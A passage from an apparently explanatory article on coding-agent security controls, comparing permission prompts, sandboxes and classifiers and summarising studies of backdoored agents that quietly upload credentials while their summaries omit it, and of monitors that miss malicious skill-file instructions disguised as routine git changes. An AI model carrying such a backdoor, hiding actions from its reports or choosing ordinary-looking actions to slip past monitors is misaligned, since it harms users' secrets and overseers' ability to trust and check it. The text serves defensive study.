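| **Cost in ordinary work** | Interruptions, and less attention to each prompt | Approval or setup for anything that needs the internet | Failed builds and later updates | Waiting for a reviewer |

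Shell start-up files are the easiest to protect because few coding tasks need to change them, so a strict rule rarely interrupts legitimate work. Their commands run whenever the user opens a terminal, which means a single harmful line can run repeatedly. In auto mode, Claude Code sends any edit to these files to the classifier, even if the user has a rule that would allow it.

Fetching and running a script is harder to forbid, because some legitimate tools are installed that way. A user who had just asked for a setup script, as in Hu and colleagues' more successful test, would probably approve the prompt. An automatic reviewer might also treat the request as consent, unless it detected that the address was wrong. The sandbox would still stop the download, but the user might then grant access because they had asked for the script.

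CI files are the weakest point in both agents' local settings. They sit inside the project folder, so both agents can normally edit them without asking. Claude Code protects many configuration files, but its published list doesn't include the folder where GitHub projects keep their CI files. The classifier checks later, when the agent commits or pushes, and blocks changes that would send secrets to a new destination. Branch protection may also come too late, since CI usually runs before review. Requiring approval for every CI edit would rarely interrupt most teams, because they don't change these files often.

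By default, Codex must ask before using the network, and therefore before pushing, while Claude Code's auto mode allows ordinary pushes without a prompt. Branch protection still applies to Claude Code's pushes. Users can also add a rule that requires a prompt for each push, which is much less tiring than approving every command.

Permission prompts, sandboxes and install checks work best together because they fail for different reasons. If a tired user approves a bad command, a sandbox can still limit the damage. Multiplying their failure rates overstates the benefit, though, because the same person often approves the prompt, chooses the sandbox settings and reviews the code.

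### Catching a backdoored agent in the act

These controls arguably make direct actions safer than latent flaws. A harmful command has to pass through the harness before it runs, so the harness can hold it, compare it with the user's request and log it. A latent flaw may be one wrong word in hundreds of lines of code, and a checker may need to understand the whole program to see why it matters.

The best evidence for this comes from *SilentCall*, in which Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained backdoors into models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. From a certain date, the agent added a second tool call to its normal work that uploaded the user's credentials. The extra call appeared in at least 99.6% of triggered requests and at most 0.6% of others.

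None of the agents' replies in the main test mentioned the upload. The original model, when shown the same call in its history, mentioned it more than 90% of the time. The poisoned models had been trained on examples in which the reply described only the legitimate work, and so learned to leave the upload out. A user who reads the agent's summary instead of its commands would have no warning.

A monitor that checked the commands did much better. A small classifier with 66 million parameters first labeled each call safe, warning or critical in about 4 milliseconds. Critical calls went to a larger model, which read the conversation and decided whether the user's request justified the call. On 10,007 shell calls, the monitor caught every malicious one and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones. It added an average of 520 milliseconds per call.

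For a task with 300 legitimate tool calls, that would mean about five false alarms and two and a half minutes of extra waiting. The small classifier alone would add almost no delay but raise about 49 false alarms, enough to make many users turn it off. A second model that is too weak can also let attacks through, as the smallest one tested did when it overruled the classifier on two malicious calls.

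The result is more encouraging because the classifier had never seen this payload in training. However, every malicious call in the test was the same command, placed in different conversations, and sending credentials to an unfamiliar address is about as suspicious as a command can be. The perfect score shows that the monitor consistently caught one obvious theft. Pallakonda and colleagues say that its performance on other payloads is a separate question.

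The experiments also suggest ways to find a backdoor before anyone uses the model. In 161 training runs, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. Backdoors were easier to catch when the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones, because they were more likely to fire on ordinary requests too. Of the 27 successful backdoors trained that way, 20 fired on more than 2% of ordinary requests, compared with 5 of the other 36.

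Even a well-hidden backdoor sometimes appeared when the researchers made the models' output much more random than usual. At the highest randomness setting, the poisoned models produced the upload on about 2% to 4% of ordinary requests, while a clean model never did in 12,000 attempts. However, a company testing a stranger's model wouldn't know which command to look for, as the researchers did.

### Fast harm that looks like normal work

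Checking a command helps only before it runs. Uploading stored keys may take a second or two, and nobody can undo it. A log can show which keys the team needs to replace, but it doesn't stop an attacker from using them before then. Codex's detailed logs are off by default, so a team has to turn them on before an incident.

Missing a harmful command is more serious than missing a latent flaw at the same stage, even if commands are easier to judge. A monitor has only one chance to stop the command, while defenders may still find the flaw months later.

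Some harmful actions also look like ordinary ones. *AgentSpy* (2026) tests a monitor that watches the requests programs make to the operating system and applies fixed rules to them. The test agent received altered skill files containing instructions to run a malicious script, and it carried out the attack in 18 of 25 runs. The monitor's misses all came from one kind of attack, in which the script added a new address to the project's list of places to push code, but the agent never pushed anything there.

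Developers make the same change whenever a project moves or they want a second copy of it. No data had leaked when the monitor missed the change, so raising an alarm would have meant guessing what would happen later. Claude Code's classifier blocks this change unless the user has named the new address. This rule should catch more attacks, but it will also interrupt some people who are only moving a project.

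Package installs are similarly hard to judge from the command. The command to install the PromptMink bait looked like any other install. To find the malware that came with it, a checker would have to read and understand unfamiliar code, much as it would to find a latent flaw. A command to push a commit that contains a subtle weakness is equally hard to judge.

Direct actions are therefore easier to catch mainly when the harm is visible in the command, as with a credential upload or a script from an unknown address. Most backdoors that researchers have tested against monitors are of this kind. An attacker who expects a monitor has good reason to prefer an action that developers perform every day, so published detection rates are probably higher than a company would see against a careful attacker.
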